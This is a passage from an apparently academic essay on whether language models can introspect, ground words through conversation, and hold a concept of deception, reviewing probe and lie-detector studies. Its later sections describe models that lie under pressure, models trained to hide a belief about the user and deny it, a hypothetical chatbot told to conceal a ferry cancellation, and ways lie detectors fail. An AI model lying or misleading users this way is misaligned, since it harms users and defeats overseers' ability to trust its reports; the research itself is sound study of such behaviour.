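This case also fits Coelho Mollo and Millière's conditions better than the detection of injected thoughts does. Training never included injections, so any signal that detects them must have developed for something else, and an injection may trigger it by accident. But users do put words into a model's replies, often to get round its safety training, and Lindsey suggests that comparing a reply with earlier predictions could help a model resist this. If post-training strengthened the comparison for that reason, the state behind "I meant to say it" would have the function of tracking what the model was about to say. It would have that function even if nobody interpreted it, although the words themselves still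 come from human speakers.

### The states a model can put into words

These experiments leave open which of a model's many internal states its words could report. Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, looked for states that make a model more likely to use a particular word, now or later. For each layer, they calculated how small changes in its vector, h, affect the final vector from which the model chooses a token, and averaged the result over many positions in 1,000 prompts:

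J = average of ∂h(final) / ∂h

They used J to derive a direction in the model's activations for each token. The averaging picks out directions that generally make a word available, whatever the model is doing. They call the set of states built from a few of these directions the "J-space".

When they asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 to think of a sport, the direction for "soccer" was active before it answered. When they replaced this with the direction for "rugby", it answered "Rugby". This is unsurprising because they had chosen directions that affect words. They then split the ordinary patterns for various concepts, like the one Lindsey used for bread, into a part inside the J-space and a part outside it. The inside part accounted for 6–7% of a typical pattern's variance, but swapping it made the new concept one of the model's five most likely answers in 59% of trials, compared with 5% when they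 swapped the outside part.

The same states are also active when the model reasons silently. To complete "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", the model has to infer that the animal is a spider. When the researchers swapped "spider" for "ant" internally, its answer changed from 8 to 6. Such swaps worked on 70% of 50 prompts. The J-space is therefore a good candidate for what "thinking about" could refer to in a language model, since the same state can guide its reasoning and determine what it reports.

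Gurnee and colleagues' paper provides weaker evidence that models notice their thoughts. In their version of the injection experiment, they began the model's reply with a claim to have detected something. The model then named the injected concept in most trials, but this couldn't test whether it would have noticed anything unprompted. In another experiment, they told the model not to think about something while copying a sentence. The direction for "damn" became prominent in 82% of trials, against 30% before post-training. They tentatively call this a trace of metacognition, but they haven't shown that the direction became prominent because the model failed to suppress the thought. The instruction alone might have caused it.

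A model's reports can also fail to match the states that drive its behaviour. The researchers gave the model a passage in Spanish and swapped "Spanish" for "French" in the J-space. The model said French when asked what language the passage was in, but still wrote fluent Spanish when asked to continue it. The information it used to write was still correct but had no effect on the report. A sincere-sounding answer about why a model did something could be mistaken in the same way.

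There is less evidence that a model's words for feelings track its states. Suppressing the J-space made the model describe its own experience in flatter, more mechanical terms, but it did the same to descriptions of a person waiting by the phone for bad news. The J-space therefore seems to support writing about experience in general, so this result gives no reason to think that "I feel" tracks a feeling in the model. Most of this evidence comes from Anthropic's studies of its own models, though Hugging Face's *J-Space* aims to reproduce a small example of the method on an open model.

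### Three ways to produce "I am not sure"

Suppose you ask a model when a small town opened its first tram line, and it answers, "1904, but I am not sure." It could have produced the last five words in at least three ways:

- By imitation, because people who write about minor tramways often hedge their dates. The model would do the same even if it had learned the right year.
- By reading the preceding text, because it had already written "1904 or possibly 1907". Anyone else could draw the same conclusion from those words.
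- From an error signal, an internal state that is stronger when the model's answer is likely to be wrong.

All three involve the model's activations, as everything it writes does. It is therefore not enough to find a state that leads to the words "not sure". The state has to distinguish right answers from wrong ones among questions that look alike. Researchers could ask thousands of questions about tram lines, record the activations just before each answer, and calculate

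u = average of a(wrong answers) − average of a(right answers)

If u also predicted errors on new questions, researchers could remove it without changing the text of the conversation. They could also replace a hesitant draft with a confident one and, because changing the text would normally change the later activations too, restore u to its earlier level.

| Intervention | Imitation | Reading the text | Error signal |
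|---|---|---|---|
| Remove u and keep the text | Still "not sure" | Still "not sure" | No longer "not sure" |
| Make the draft confident and restore u | Still "not sure" | No longer "not sure" | Still "not sure" |

Removing u might only make the model less likely to use the phrase "not sure". To check this, the researchers could ask the model to answer A if it is sure and B if it isn't, and swap the letters halfway through. They could also ask whether a character in a story is sure. If removing u changed the model's answers about itself with either lettering, but not its answers about the character, its words about being sure would depend on its own error signal.

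The evidence Lindsey reviews supports parts of this account. Kadavath and colleagues found that, in the right format, larger models give their answers reasonably well-calibrated probabilities, which means that answers given a probability of 70% are right about 70% of the time. Lin and colleagues trained GPT-3 to express calibrated uncertainty in words. So models have information about their likely errors and can learn to put it into words. But calibration alone doesn't distinguish between the three explanations, because a model could learn to hedge on harder kinds of question without monitoring its own answers.

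An earlier case study by Lindsey and colleagues found a mechanism that responds to whether a model knows of a person or thing. It appeared to work separately from the mechanisms that retrieve facts about them. Lindsey takes this as an example of self-knowledge without introspection. If "I am not sure" depended on such a mechanism, the phrase could still pass the causal test, but it would track whether the town was familiar rather than whether the date was right. The model might then be confident about a famous town's tramway even if it knew nothing about the tramway.

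"Unsure" therefore depends on the outside world in a way that "thinking about" may not. A state can count as predicting error only if the model's answers can be wrong by some standard, and the model's activations can't establish whether the first tram ran in 1904. That takes a record of the opening, or somebody who can tell the model it has the wrong year.

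## What conversation with users adds

A user can tell a model that it has the wrong year, but a training corpus already contains many examples of people correcting one another. If conversation can ground anything that a fixed corpus can't, it must be because the user is responding to something the model itself wrote, or is talking about something the corpus never mentions.

For example, a user tells a text-only model that the hedge behind her house is full of small, sour, blue-black fruits, and asks what she could make with them. The model suggests damson jam. She replies that they are sloes, because damsons are bigger and these bushes have thorns all over. The model apologises and suggests sloe gin.

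### Where the correction goes

The user's reply immediately becomes part of the text from which the model predicts its next message. Attention carries information from "sloes" and "thorns" into the vectors for later tokens, so the rest of the advice is about sloes. The causal path runs from the bush, through the user and her message, to the model's activations. *LLMs and people both learn to form conventions* (Jones, Lombardi and colleagues, 2026) notes that language models are especially good at adapting to patterns in their immediate context. The model's weights don't change, however, so the effect ends with the conversation.

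Some chatbots also carry memories from one conversation to the next. A common method is to save a transcript or a short note, such as "has sloes in her hedge", and insert it into a later prompt. This doesn't change the weights either, so the model has only the inserted text from the earlier conversation. If the note leaves out the thorns, the model will later have the name of the fruit but not the reason its first answer was wrong.

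Training on conversations changes the model's weights, as any post-training does. On Coelho Mollo and Millière's account, this is the clearest way for conversation to give an internal state a new function, since training can preserve the state because it helps the model tell, for example, sloes from damsons.

| | Where the correction is kept | Do the weights change? | Whose answers it affects |
|---|---|---|---|
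| Correction within a conversation | The text of the conversation | No | This user's, until the conversation ends |
| Memory between conversations | Saved notes or transcripts | No | This user's, in later conversations |
| Training on conversations | The weights | Yes | Those of everyone who uses the new version |

### What it fixes and what it leaves open

The correction changes which word the model applies to the fruit in this hedge. If the externalists are right, "sloe" and "damson" already had their referents, because the model inherited both words from people who use them for the right fruit. The conversation also lets the model use "your sloes" to refer to the fruit on these particular bushes, which no text in its corpus mentions.

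The correction doesn't show why the model made the mistake. The model may have had a poor concept of a damson, or it may have had a good one and jumped to a conclusion because people write a lot about damson jam. One correction about sloes also doesn't show whether the model would recognise a description of bullaces, another small, dark wild plum.

It is also unclear what the new answer depends on. An experimenter could find out by repeating the conversation with a false correction, in which the user describes tiny fruit on thorny bushes and insists they are damsons. If the model agrees, it is following the user's word. If it points out that the thorns suggest sloes, it is comparing the word with the description.

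The model could have avoided the mistake by asking whether the bushes had thorns. The user would have done the looking, but the answer would have depended on the bushes themselves. A corpus contains answers only to questions that other people asked about other hedges. This seems to be the best argument that conversation adds something, though the advantage depends on the model asking. The model's situation resembles that of Sloman's machine, which learned about the world through a terminal.

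### How people settle on a name

People ask such questions constantly, often without noticing. *Grounding in Communication* (Clark and Brennan, 1991) gives the example of Alan, who asks Barbara whether she and her husband have a car. She says "have a car?", he says "yeah", and then she answers no. Clark and Brennan say that Alan hadn't asked his question until Barbara understood it. A contribution to a conversation has a presentation phase, in which one person says something, and an acceptance phase, in which the other gives evidence of having understood it.

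A listener may show understanding with an "uh huh", a fitting reply or continued attention. The speaker and listener keep going until both believe the listener has understood well enough for their current purposes, which Clark and Brennan call the grounding criterion. The two people also try to keep their joint effort low. A speaker may offer a rough description and let the listener improve it, because finding the perfect phrase alone would take more work.

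Clark and Wilkes-Gibbs (1986), in *Referring as a collaborative process*, studied this with a picture-matching task. Two students sat on either side of a screen, each with the same 12 tangrams, which are figures made from simple geometric shapes. One student, the director, described the figures in a set order so that the other, the matcher, could arrange them in the same order. They did this six times, with a new order each time. The director first described one figure as a person ice skating with two arms stuck out in front, and by the end called it "the ice skater".

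Psychologists call a temporary agreement like this a conceptual pact. Coelho Mollo and Millière are right that speakers must already have meanings to negotiate one, since both partners knew what an ice skater was. But the partners connected "the ice skater" with that card themselves, because nothing in English does. They could check the connection because the matcher had to put the right card in the right place.

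A later experiment by Schober and Clark tested whether people understand a conversation better when they take part in it than when they only hear it. *LVLMs and Humans Ground Differently in Referential Communication* (Zeng, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports that people who overheard such conversations did worse than the matchers, who could ask questions. A system learning from a corpus is in much the same position as an overhearer.

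*LVLMs are Bad at Overhearing Human Referential Communication* (2025) tested vision-language models, which take images as well as text, as overhearers of conversations in which pairs of people matched every picture correctly in every round. The models did much worse than human overhearers and, unlike them, did not improve with repetition. This shows that the models made poor use of the conversations, but it doesn't show that taking part would have helped them.

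### Robots that play language games

The AI researcher Luc Steels showed how a machine could acquire words through exchanges like these. In his language games, two robots look at the same scene, and a typical round goes as follows:

1. The speaker picks an object and finds a category that sets it apart, such as red.
2. It says the word it links most strongly with that category, or invents one if it has none.
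3. The hearer finds the category it links most strongly with the word and points to an object that fits.
4. The speaker signals success or failure. After a failure, it points to the object it meant.
5. Both robots strengthen the links that would have worked and weaken the others.

Suppose the speaker uses "wabo" for red, while the hearer links the word to "large" with strength 0.5 and to "red" with strength 0.4. The scene contains a large blue square and a small red circle. The speaker says "wabo", the hearer points to the square, and the speaker corrects it by pointing to the circle. The hearer then lowers its link with "large" to 0.4 and raises the one with "red" to 0.5, so it would point to the circle if it heard "wabo" in the same scene again.

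But if the scene had contained a large red square and a small blue circle, the hearer would have pointed to the right object for the wrong reason, and this success would have strengthened the wrong link. The robots must succeed in many different scenes before their success is good evidence that they use the word for the same thing. One correction about sloes is weak evidence for the same reason.

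*Symbol Grounding* (2009), a collection edited by Tony Belpaeme, contrasts this approach with the classical view, in which each person or machine grounds its symbols alone. In a language game, the scene limits what a word could mean, and the other player determines which of the remaining meanings is correct. *Machines of Meaning* (Nunes and Antunes, 2024) reports that Steels thinks the symbol grounding problem has been solved. His games are at least a working example of how perception and conversation can together give new words a use.

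### When only one partner can see

If the robots are in separate rooms and can exchange only words, neither can point, and the speaker can't see which object the hearer picked. If "wabo" is their only word, they could use it for different things indefinitely without finding out. If they already share words like "colour" and "size", one can ask what the other means by it. A language game without a shared scene can therefore extend a set of meanings, but it has trouble establishing the first ones.

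A conversation between a user and a text-only model is a lopsided version of this game because only the user can see the hedge. Her messages have to provide both the description and the signal of success. If she writes that the gin was good, that is some evidence that the model's advice suited the fruit, but the gin might also have been good if the fruit had been damsons.

Sometimes the user and the model are discussing a text. If the user pastes in a draft letter and calls one part of it "the grumpy paragraph", the model has that paragraph in its context just as she has it on her screen. It can use the name, change the paragraph and check the result against her reply. A text-only system can therefore play something close to a full language game about sentences, though not about physical things such as sloes.

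Nunes and Antunes define grounding as the process by which an agent updates its model of the world by experiencing contexts in which a symbol is relevant to its goals. They think the agent must experience those contexts and also interact with a community that uses the symbol. A text-only model has the interaction in both examples, but it encounters the context directly only in the letter example. This leaves open whether the model has goals that could make the context relevant.

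### How often models ask

In *Grounding Gaps in Language Model Generations*, Shaikh, Gligorić and colleagues (2023) took real conversations involving a teacher, an emotional supporter or a persuader, and had GPT-3.5 write that person's next message at each point. On average, its messages were 77.5% less likely than the human ones to contain a request for clarification, a follow-up question or an acknowledgement. The human emotional supporters asked for clarification in about 3% of their messages, and the model never did.

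The study concluded that training on people's preferences makes this worse, but the results for one open model, Mistral, are more mixed. In the emotional support conversations, the version with preference training produced follow-up questions less often than the version without it (in 16% of messages against 20%) but acknowledgements more often (19% against 12%). Its timing of each also matched people's less closely, though the margins of error were wide.

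GPT-3.5 is out of date, and a simulated conversation leaves out the user's reaction. A later study, *Navigating Rifts in Human-LLM Grounding* (Shaikh, Mozannar and colleagues, 2025), used logs of people talking to OpenAI's models. The models asked for clarification in 2% of their turns, a third as often as their users did. In a comparison set where a person played the assistant, the person also asked in only 2% of turns. Those conversations may have needed fewer questions.

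How often users had to make corrections is better evidence of a problem. Corrections and restated requests made up about 23% of users' turns with the models, compared with 7% when a person played the assistant. Misunderstandings also tended to persist. In one set of logs, the chance that a user's turn dealt with one rose from 12% at the start to 30% if the user's previous turn had too. In 45% of their turns, the models gave more than the user had requested instead of asking what the user wanted.

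The two studies seem to disagree about acknowledgements because they counted different things. The earlier study counted only messages that did nothing except acknowledge, such as "I see". The later one, which found that models produce too many acknowledgements, also counted openings that repeat the request, such as "I can help you write a story". A model can produce these openings whether or not it has interpreted the request correctly, so they are poor evidence of understanding in Clark and Brennan's sense.

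The later study also collected 1,740 opening messages, some of which a model should respond to with a question, and tested models on part of them. Models including GPT-4o and o3-mini averaged 23%, below the 33% expected by chance. They did almost perfectly when no question was needed but got only about 2% right when one was. A small Llama model reached 54% when another program predicted whether it should ask and prompted it accordingly. Part of that gain comes from how the test was built, because similar programs had chosen its messages. Much stronger models have since replaced the ones tested, so the scores don't show how often current models ask.

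### Baskets without names

In newer experiments, models do the picture-matching task. Zeng and colleagues used photographs of baskets, because people have no ready-made names for them. They formed 89 pairs from people and GPT-5.2, in every combination of roles. Each pair matched 12 baskets in four rounds, for a total of 356 dialogues. GPT-5.2 could see the photographs, which gave it an advantage over a text-only system.

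| Director | Matcher | Pairs | Accuracy over four rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person | Person | 32 | Rose from 80% to over 90% |
| GPT-5.2 | GPT-5.2 | 18 | Fell from 92% to 77% |
| GPT-5.2 | Person | 17 | Started at 85% and fell by about 15 points a round |
| Person | GPT-5.2 | 22 | Started lowest and did not improve |

One human pair came to call a basket the "scary rodent", and another referred to "the one we worked hard on last time". As director, GPT-5.2 kept giving long descriptions and in later rounds sometimes described the baskets in the wrong order. As matcher, it tended to repeat the whole description back. Zeng and colleagues conclude that the model showed no hint of being able to build common ground.

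This conclusion is probably too strong. When Jones and colleagues had two copies of GPT-5 play with tangrams, the pairs' accuracy rose from 56% to 99%. Their messages barely got shorter, from 58 words to 56, while those of human pairs fell from 20 words to 6. Pairs of a person and a model were only about 70% accurate at the end. Prompting the model to be brief and use analogies made its messages about as short as a person's, but mixed pairs were still less accurate than human pairs.

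A follow-up experiment in *Implicit vs. Explicit Prompting Strategies for LVLMs in Referential Communication* (Zeng, Paige and colleagues, 2026) helps explain the difference. The original basket experiment showed the model each round's picture only once. The follow-up kept the earlier pictures and transcripts in the prompt, and pairs of models were highly accurate. The earlier decline may therefore be partly due to missing pictures, although the two experiments also differed in other ways.

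The follow-up also found that GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.5 stayed wordy when prompted to be informative but concise. When forcefully instructed to use as few words as possible, GPT-5.5 needed only about 33 words to describe all 12 baskets by the fifth round, with 97.5% accuracy. So these models can use short names, but the task alone didn't lead them to.

The length of a description matters less for reference than these studies might suggest, because a long description can pick out a basket as well as a short one. People shorten theirs to save effort. It matters more whether a model's words depend on its history with a particular partner. Wang, Mishra and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Aligned but Not Partner-Specific* by comparing real pairs with artificial ones, made by combining rounds from different pairs that had described the same tangram at a similar stage. Human partners shared more words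 than the artificial human pairs did. For GPT-5, the overlap in real and artificial pairs was statistically indistinguishable, so its two copies probably used the same words out of habit rather than by agreement.

The habit can't explain everything. The copies in Jones's experiment began with low accuracy and their weights never changed, so something in the conversation or the feedback must have helped them. The directors generally reused more of a description if it had worked the last time, except for GPT-5 when its partner was a person. That exception disappeared with the prompt to behave more like people. A model can evidently use a signal of success within a conversation, but whether it does seems to depend heavily on the partner and the prompt.

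### Learning from what users write back

Developers could make models better at this by training them on how conversations turn out. Jones and colleagues describe earlier work in which models formed conventions with human listeners only after training that rewarded both success and short messages. Zeng and colleagues report that another team's training shortened models' messages by up to 26%. In these cases, the researchers set tasks with a clear measure of success, which ordinary users rarely provide.

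A user's silence is especially hard to interpret. Clark and Wilkes-Gibbs point out that a listener who lets a conversation continue signals only that she thinks she has understood, or wants to seem as if she has. In one of the logs that Shaikh and colleagues studied, users with several conversations repeated or corrected a request from the previous half hour in 10.7% of their sessions. Anyone who read only the earlier session might have thought it was a success.

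Suppose a model wrongly calls a fruit a damson in 100 conversations and correctly calls it a sloe in 100 others. Fifteen users correct the wrong answer, while the other 85 don't notice or don't bother. Five users mistakenly object to the right answer. Corrections are fairly reliable here, since 15 of the 20 are right. But if developers treat silence as approval, they reward the wrong answer 85 times and the right one 95 times. Training would still slightly favour the right answer, but a common mistake among users could reverse the result.

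Developers also need a way to find corrections among huge numbers of messages. Shaikh and colleagues used GPT-4o-mini to label each turn, and its labels scored about 0.75 for agreement with human labels, where 1 is a perfect match. The human labellers had also disagreed at first, especially over whether a question was a clarification or a follow-up. Labelling adds a step to the causal path. The bush affects the user, who may write a correction, but the correction can change the weights only if another model recognises it.

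Users' replies can still be useful for grounding. Even noisy replies can carry information about sloes if enough independent users supply them, and a corpus is noisy too. But a reply about one hedge changes the model's weights only if developers choose to train on it, and what the model learns depends on how they turn the reply into a reward.

### Contact through other people

In *Talking About Large Language Models*, Shanahan (2023) argues that a bare language model has nothing outside itself to measure its words against once training is over. A chatbot built on one has some contact with external reality because users reply to it, so he thinks it starts to make sense to ask whether the chatbot has beliefs. But if it has no other contact, he says that it "cannot participate fully in the human language game of truth", because it can't investigate the world as a person or an animal can. He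 thinks cameras, search tools and robot bodies would each make it more appropriate to talk of belief.

One reply is that people learn most things from testimony, or what others tell them. You know your date of birth only because somebody told you or wrote it down. The user with the hedge probably learned the word "sloe" the same way, and may have accepted without checking that damson trees have few thorns. If she can have a belief about damson trees without investigating them herself, then not having investigated them can't by itself prevent a chatbot from having one.

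Shanahan could answer that she has investigated plenty of other things. She has learned from her own experience that some people are unreliable, and she could visit an orchard if she doubted what she had heard about damsons. A text-only model can check what one person says only against other text. This seems a good reason to think that its beliefs, if it has any, would have weaker support than hers. It is less of a reason to deny that its words refer, since Luke could refer to Peano without being able to check anything about him.

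The difference is also partly a matter of degree. A model can ask a second question, compare the answer with what it learned in training, and notice that the "damsons" a user describes have the thorns of a sloe bush. But it depends on the user for every fact about her hedge. If she invents a consistent story about bushes that don't exist, the model receives the same kind of text as it would from someone standing next to a real hedge.

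## How far dialogue can ground the concept of deception

A user who describes a hedge that doesn't exist is trying to deceive the model, but she may not be lying to it. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Definition of Lying and Deception* (2008), the traditional definition says you can lie only to somebody you take to be a person, which rules out lying to goldfish and robots. If externalists are right, a model's word "deceive" already refers to deceiving. It is harder to say whether a text-only system could have a concept of deception good enough to tell it from honest mistakes, including in the system's own answers.

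### Lying, deceiving and being wrong

On the traditional definition, you lie to somebody when you make a statement you believe to be false and intend them to believe it. The statement may turn out to be true. In Jean-Paul Sartre's story *The Wall*, a prisoner tells his guards that his comrade is hiding in the cemetery. He thinks this is untrue, but the comrade happens to be there. The prisoner has lied, although the guards end up with a true belief. A girl who falsely says she has no homework has also lied, even if nobody believes her. According to *Lying and Deception*, several philosophers deny that a liar must intend to deceive.

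*Probing the Limits of the Lie Detector Approach to LLM Deception* (Berger, 2026) gives the traditional definition of deceiving as intentionally causing a false belief that the deceiver also believes to be false. An attempt that doesn't cause a false belief is therefore not deception. Deceiving someone doesn't require a false statement, though. In one of the encyclopedia's examples, John asks Mary whether she has seen her ex-boyfriend Valentino this week, and she answers that Valentino has had mononucleosis for the past two weeks. This is true, but she went on a date with him the night before.

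Deception by speech therefore has four parts: what the speaker believes, what she says, her intention to mislead, and the hearer's false belief. A speaker who makes an error says what she believes and doesn't intend to mislead. A liar says something she doesn't believe. Mary believes what she says, but she intends John to draw a false conclusion from it.

A text-only system can contain both the speaker's belief and the speaker's statement, if it has anything like beliefs. Internal reflection could then connect the word "lie" with a mismatch between the two. The hearer's belief is outside the system, and the only evidence of it in a conversation is what the user writes. A robot could also watch the user act on what she had heard, but like a person, it would still have no direct access to her beliefs. The intention to mislead is harder to classify as inside or outside the system, because it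 is a state of the speaker that concerns the hearer's belief.

### Looking for what a model takes to be true

One way to look for a model's beliefs is to use a truth probe, which learns to tell true statements from false ones. Levinstein and Herrmann (2023) tried this on LLaMA 30b, an early model from Meta, in *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*. Probes trained on statements about other subjects correctly classified 81% to 83% of statements about science, depending on the layer. On negated statements, such as "The earth doesn't orbit the sun", they were right only 37% to 41% of the time, worse than guessing. Adding the original science statements and some negated statements about companies to the training data raised this only to 53% to 60%. The probes had probably learned something that correlates with truth in simple sentences but not in negated ones.

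*Probing the Geometry of Truth* (2025) suggests that such failures may depend more on the language model than on the probe, so probes might work better on newer models. But even a successful probe shows only that something separates the two sets of sentences. *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (2024) therefore also requires a belief-like state to be coherent. If a probe gives "Paris is in France" a probability of 0.9, it should give the negation 0.1. It should also never rate "Paris is in France and Proust was a French author" more probable than either half.

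Researchers also trained later probes on negated statements, but von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, found that many of these probes track something other than truth. They collected 8,916 answers from three models, which responded both as a helpful assistant and in a role such as a flat-earther or a medieval physician. They counted an answer as a lie if it contradicted what the model consistently says as an assistant. This definition is broader than the philosophers', because a model playing a flat-earther may not intend to mislead anyone.

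The table gives some of their results for Llama 3.3 70B. Each score is the chance that the probe ranks a true answer above a false one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 0 means the probe always ranks the false answer higher.

| What the probe learned from | Each answer after its own prompt | All answers after the role-play prompt | Obedience test |
|---|---|---|---|
| True and false statements | 0.899 | 0.885 | 0.105 |
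| Characters with a reason to be honest or to deceive | 0.941 | 0.819 | 0.393 |
| Answers to "Did you lie?" | 0.901 | 0.328 | 0.141 |
| True and false statements, and questions with an instruction to answer wrongly | 0.980 | 0.976 | 1.000 |

In the first column of scores, a probe can score well by detecting the role-play prompt, since only the false answers follow it. The next column removes this clue. In the obedience test, the model is told to add 7 and 6 and put the answer in square brackets. The right answer, "(13)", breaks the bracket instruction, while the wrong answer, "[11]", follows it. A probe that scores 0.105 picks the wrong answer over the right one about nine times in ten.

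The bottom row is von Klinski and colleagues' own probe. They trained it on cases where obeying meant answering wrongly, so its perfect score for obedience is unsurprising. Its score on the role-play answers is better evidence, because its training included no such characters. That score suggests that a model playing a flat-earther still carries information about what it would say as an assistant. The probes may have other confusions that haven't been found yet. In another model, Gemma 4, the "Did you lie?" probe did almost perfectly on the obedience test and two similar tests, but scored only 0.171 on the role-play answers.

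### What a model says under pressure

Ren, Agarwal and colleagues (2025), in *The MASK Benchmark*, measured a model's beliefs without looking at its activations. For each of 1,500 examples, they asked the model a neutral question three times, with two further checks if the answer was yes or no. They counted a consistent answer as the model's belief. They then gave the model a reason to say something else, and counted its statement as a lie if it differed from that belief.

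Suppose a model correctly says under neutral questioning that the US poverty rate in 2020 was about 11%, but puts it at 4% in a press statement. MASK counts this as a lie. If the model had given 4% both times, it would have been wrong but honest. MASK would also count Sartre's prisoner as a liar, because it compares his statement with his belief, not the facts.

The ten models in the main comparison lied in 26.6% (Claude 3.7 Sonnet) to 63.0% (Grok 2) of examples. Newer models have since replaced them, but the relation between lying and error is still informative. Across 27 models, those trained with more compute generally held more accurate beliefs (a rank correlation of 0.87) but were less honest (−0.60). A test that measured only knowledge could not have produced these opposite trends.

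Ren and colleagues also took GPT-4o out of its role and asked it about the answer it had just given. Its reports of having lied agreed with their labels in 83.6% of cases. GPT-4o could evidently distinguish many of its lies from its honest answers, but it could have done so without internal reflection, by answering the question again and comparing the result with what it had written.

MASK assumes that the model intends to mislead, based on how the examples were written, and doesn't test whether it does. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (Smith, Chughtai and Nanda, 2025) gives an example in which the model is a secret agent and the President asks whether some documents are safe. Gemini 2.5 Pro begins its reply by describing itself snapping to attention with a ramrod posture. MASK would label the reassurance that follows as dishonest, but it reads like fiction, and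 an actor who speaks false lines isn't lying.

A prompt can also change what a model takes to be true. When Smith and colleagues told Gemini that it was Qwen, another company's model, they found it very hard to get Gemini to say otherwise. If Gemini had come to believe this, it was mistaken rather than lying.

Smith and colleagues add that the best evidence of a lie is often an action that contradicts it, and that a model which only converses has no actions to compare with its words. The second claim seems slightly too strong. In *Did you lie?*, Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026) trained a model to believe that its user is female and to deny knowing this. When the user asked for a French translation of a sentence about going to the bakery, the model wrote "je suis allée", with the feminine ending. When she asked whether it thought she was male or female, it said it had no information. The translation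 is only text, but the model used the information to produce it, much as people use their beliefs when they act.

Cooney and colleagues made 13 models with hidden beliefs or habits like this and tested four lie detectors on them. One was a type of probe that Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues introduced in 2025 to detect strategic deception. They reported that it caught at least 96% of deceptive answers while wrongly flagging 1% of honest ones. Cooney and colleagues found a mistake in the code that set the threshold, and correcting it reduced the share of deceptive answers caught to 73.2%.

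They then compared lies that a prompt asked for with lies that came from training. For the three detectors that use activations or token probabilities, median balanced accuracy (chance is 0.5) fell from 0.81–0.85 on prompted lies to 0.50–0.65 on trained ones. A likely reason is that these detectors partly detect the prompt to lie rather than the mismatch itself, which would fit von Klinski and colleagues' results.

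The fourth detector, a model that read the reasoning written before each answer, scored 0.82 on the trained lies. Part of its advantage comes from Cooney and colleagues' choice of models that state their hidden beliefs in that reasoning. But written reasoning gives a model one way to apply the word "lie" to itself, by comparing what it wrote in private with what it told the user, although anyone else who could read both texts could make the same comparison.

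### Meaning to mislead

Deception ranges from a stick insect, which misleads predators without doing anything, to a poker player, who bluffs because of what she expects her opponent to conclude. Smith and colleagues discuss a case that is harder to classify, a dog that whines at the door as if it needed the toilet and then goes out to play. The dog may understand what its owner will think, or it may have learned only that whining opens the door. If it whines just as much when the owner is clearly sceptical, it is probably acting out of habit.

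A similar test should work in conversation. Suppose a model gives a user named Alice a misleading answer, and in a second version of the conversation she first mentions that she already knows the truth. The model should now answer differently if it gave the first answer because of what Alice would believe, but presumably not if it had simply learned to give wrong answers to anyone called Alice. So a model can't intend to mislead unless its answers depend on some estimate of what the hearer believes.

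Text seems able to teach a model quite a lot about deception. Berger gave three small models 97 questions, each with an honest answer, a false one and a true but misleading one, and asked them to deceive without lying. After two worked examples, Gemma chose the misleading truth 74 times, Llama 67 times and Mistral 22 times, when chance would give about 32. If having a concept is partly being able to sort things by it, Gemma and Llama had some of the concept of a misleading truth.

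Berger then tested whether truth probes would flag these answers. For Llama, a probe trained on standalone statements flagged 84% of the lies but only 54% of the misleading truths, along with 23% of the honest answers. When he trained the probe on statements that answered a question, it flagged 84% of the lies, 74% of the misleading truths and 7% of the honest answers.

Berger concludes that training in dialogue can help probes detect deception that involves no lies, but the probe may have been responding to irrelevance instead. When the question was what hippos eat, the misleading option was that most African predators hunt medium-sized prey, which barely answers the question. You could check by adding an option that is true and irrelevant but not misleading, such as that hippos spend much of the day in water.

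The experiment had no hearer to mislead, and Berger decided in advance which answers were misleading. He suggests that future work should look for a model's second-order beliefs, which are beliefs about what someone else believes. To check whether such a belief is correct, researchers would have to compare it with what a real hearer came to think.

### A ferry that didn't run

Suppose a user asks a ferry company's text-only chatbot whether she can get back from an island on Sunday evening. The next day she writes, "You told me there was a ferry at 6.30. I waited an hour and it never came." This could have happened in at least three ways.

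| | What the chatbot's instructions contain | What it writes |
|---|---|---|
| Error | An old timetable with a 6.30 ferry | "There's a ferry at 6.30." |
| Lie | The timetable, a notice that the 6.30 is cancelled, and a request to keep this quiet | "There's a ferry at 6.30." |
| Misleading truth | The same timetable, notice and request | "The Sunday timetable has a ferry at 6.30." |

Assume that in the second and third versions the chatbot answers as it does to stop the user finding out. In all three versions, she ends up with the same false belief and makes the same complaint. The model can learn from the complaint what she believed, but not whether the answer was an error or a lie. Even if she writes "You lied to me", she is guessing, because she never saw the instructions.

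The model can distinguish the error from the lie by rereading its instructions and comparing them with its answer. This comparison doesn't identify the misleading truth, because the timetable does list the ferry. That answer is misleading because of what the user would naturally take it to mean, and her reply confirms that she took it that way.

The model could probably have predicted this from its training text, which describes many deceptions from both sides. Berger recounts an American court case in which a Mr Bronston, asked whether he had ever had a Swiss bank account, replied that his company had once had one. That was true, but he had also had one himself. A description like this supplies the speaker's knowledge, his words and the false conclusion he invited. The ferry conversation adds a case in which the model said the words itself and the person who believed them can tell it so.

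Rereading the instructions is only reading text. Internal reflection would matter more if the model had learned about the cancellation in training, because the conversation would then contain no record of it. To tell whether its answer was deceptive, the model would need information about what it took to be true when it wrote the answer. Answering the question again wouldn't help, because the user has just said that no ferry came.

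Her complaint may also change the states that the model would have to consult. Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*, trained probes to tell factual from non-factual answers and applied them over the course of conversations with Gemma 3. In a conversation where the model plays a spiritual being, the probe came to classify answers about that topic as non-factual when it had earlier classified them as factual, and vice versa. Its results for general science questions changed little. A model that checked only its present state could therefore misjudge what it had "known" the day before.

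A model can retain some information about its earlier states. In Lindsey's experiments, a model's claim to have meant a particular word depended partly on its activations before the word appeared. But a chatbot intends to write "6.30" in both the error and the lie. To tell them apart, it would also need some trace of whether it believed the ferry was running.

After a model says something false, its next reply is weak evidence of whether it lied or was mistaken. *Depth-Wise Activation Steering for Honest Language Models* (2025) lists "doubling down" as one of MASK's six kinds of prompt. These prompts test whether a model sticks to a falsehood it has already told. Someone who was merely mistaken has little reason to keep insisting on the claim, but people do defend their mistakes, and a model may apologise whether it lied or was mistaken.

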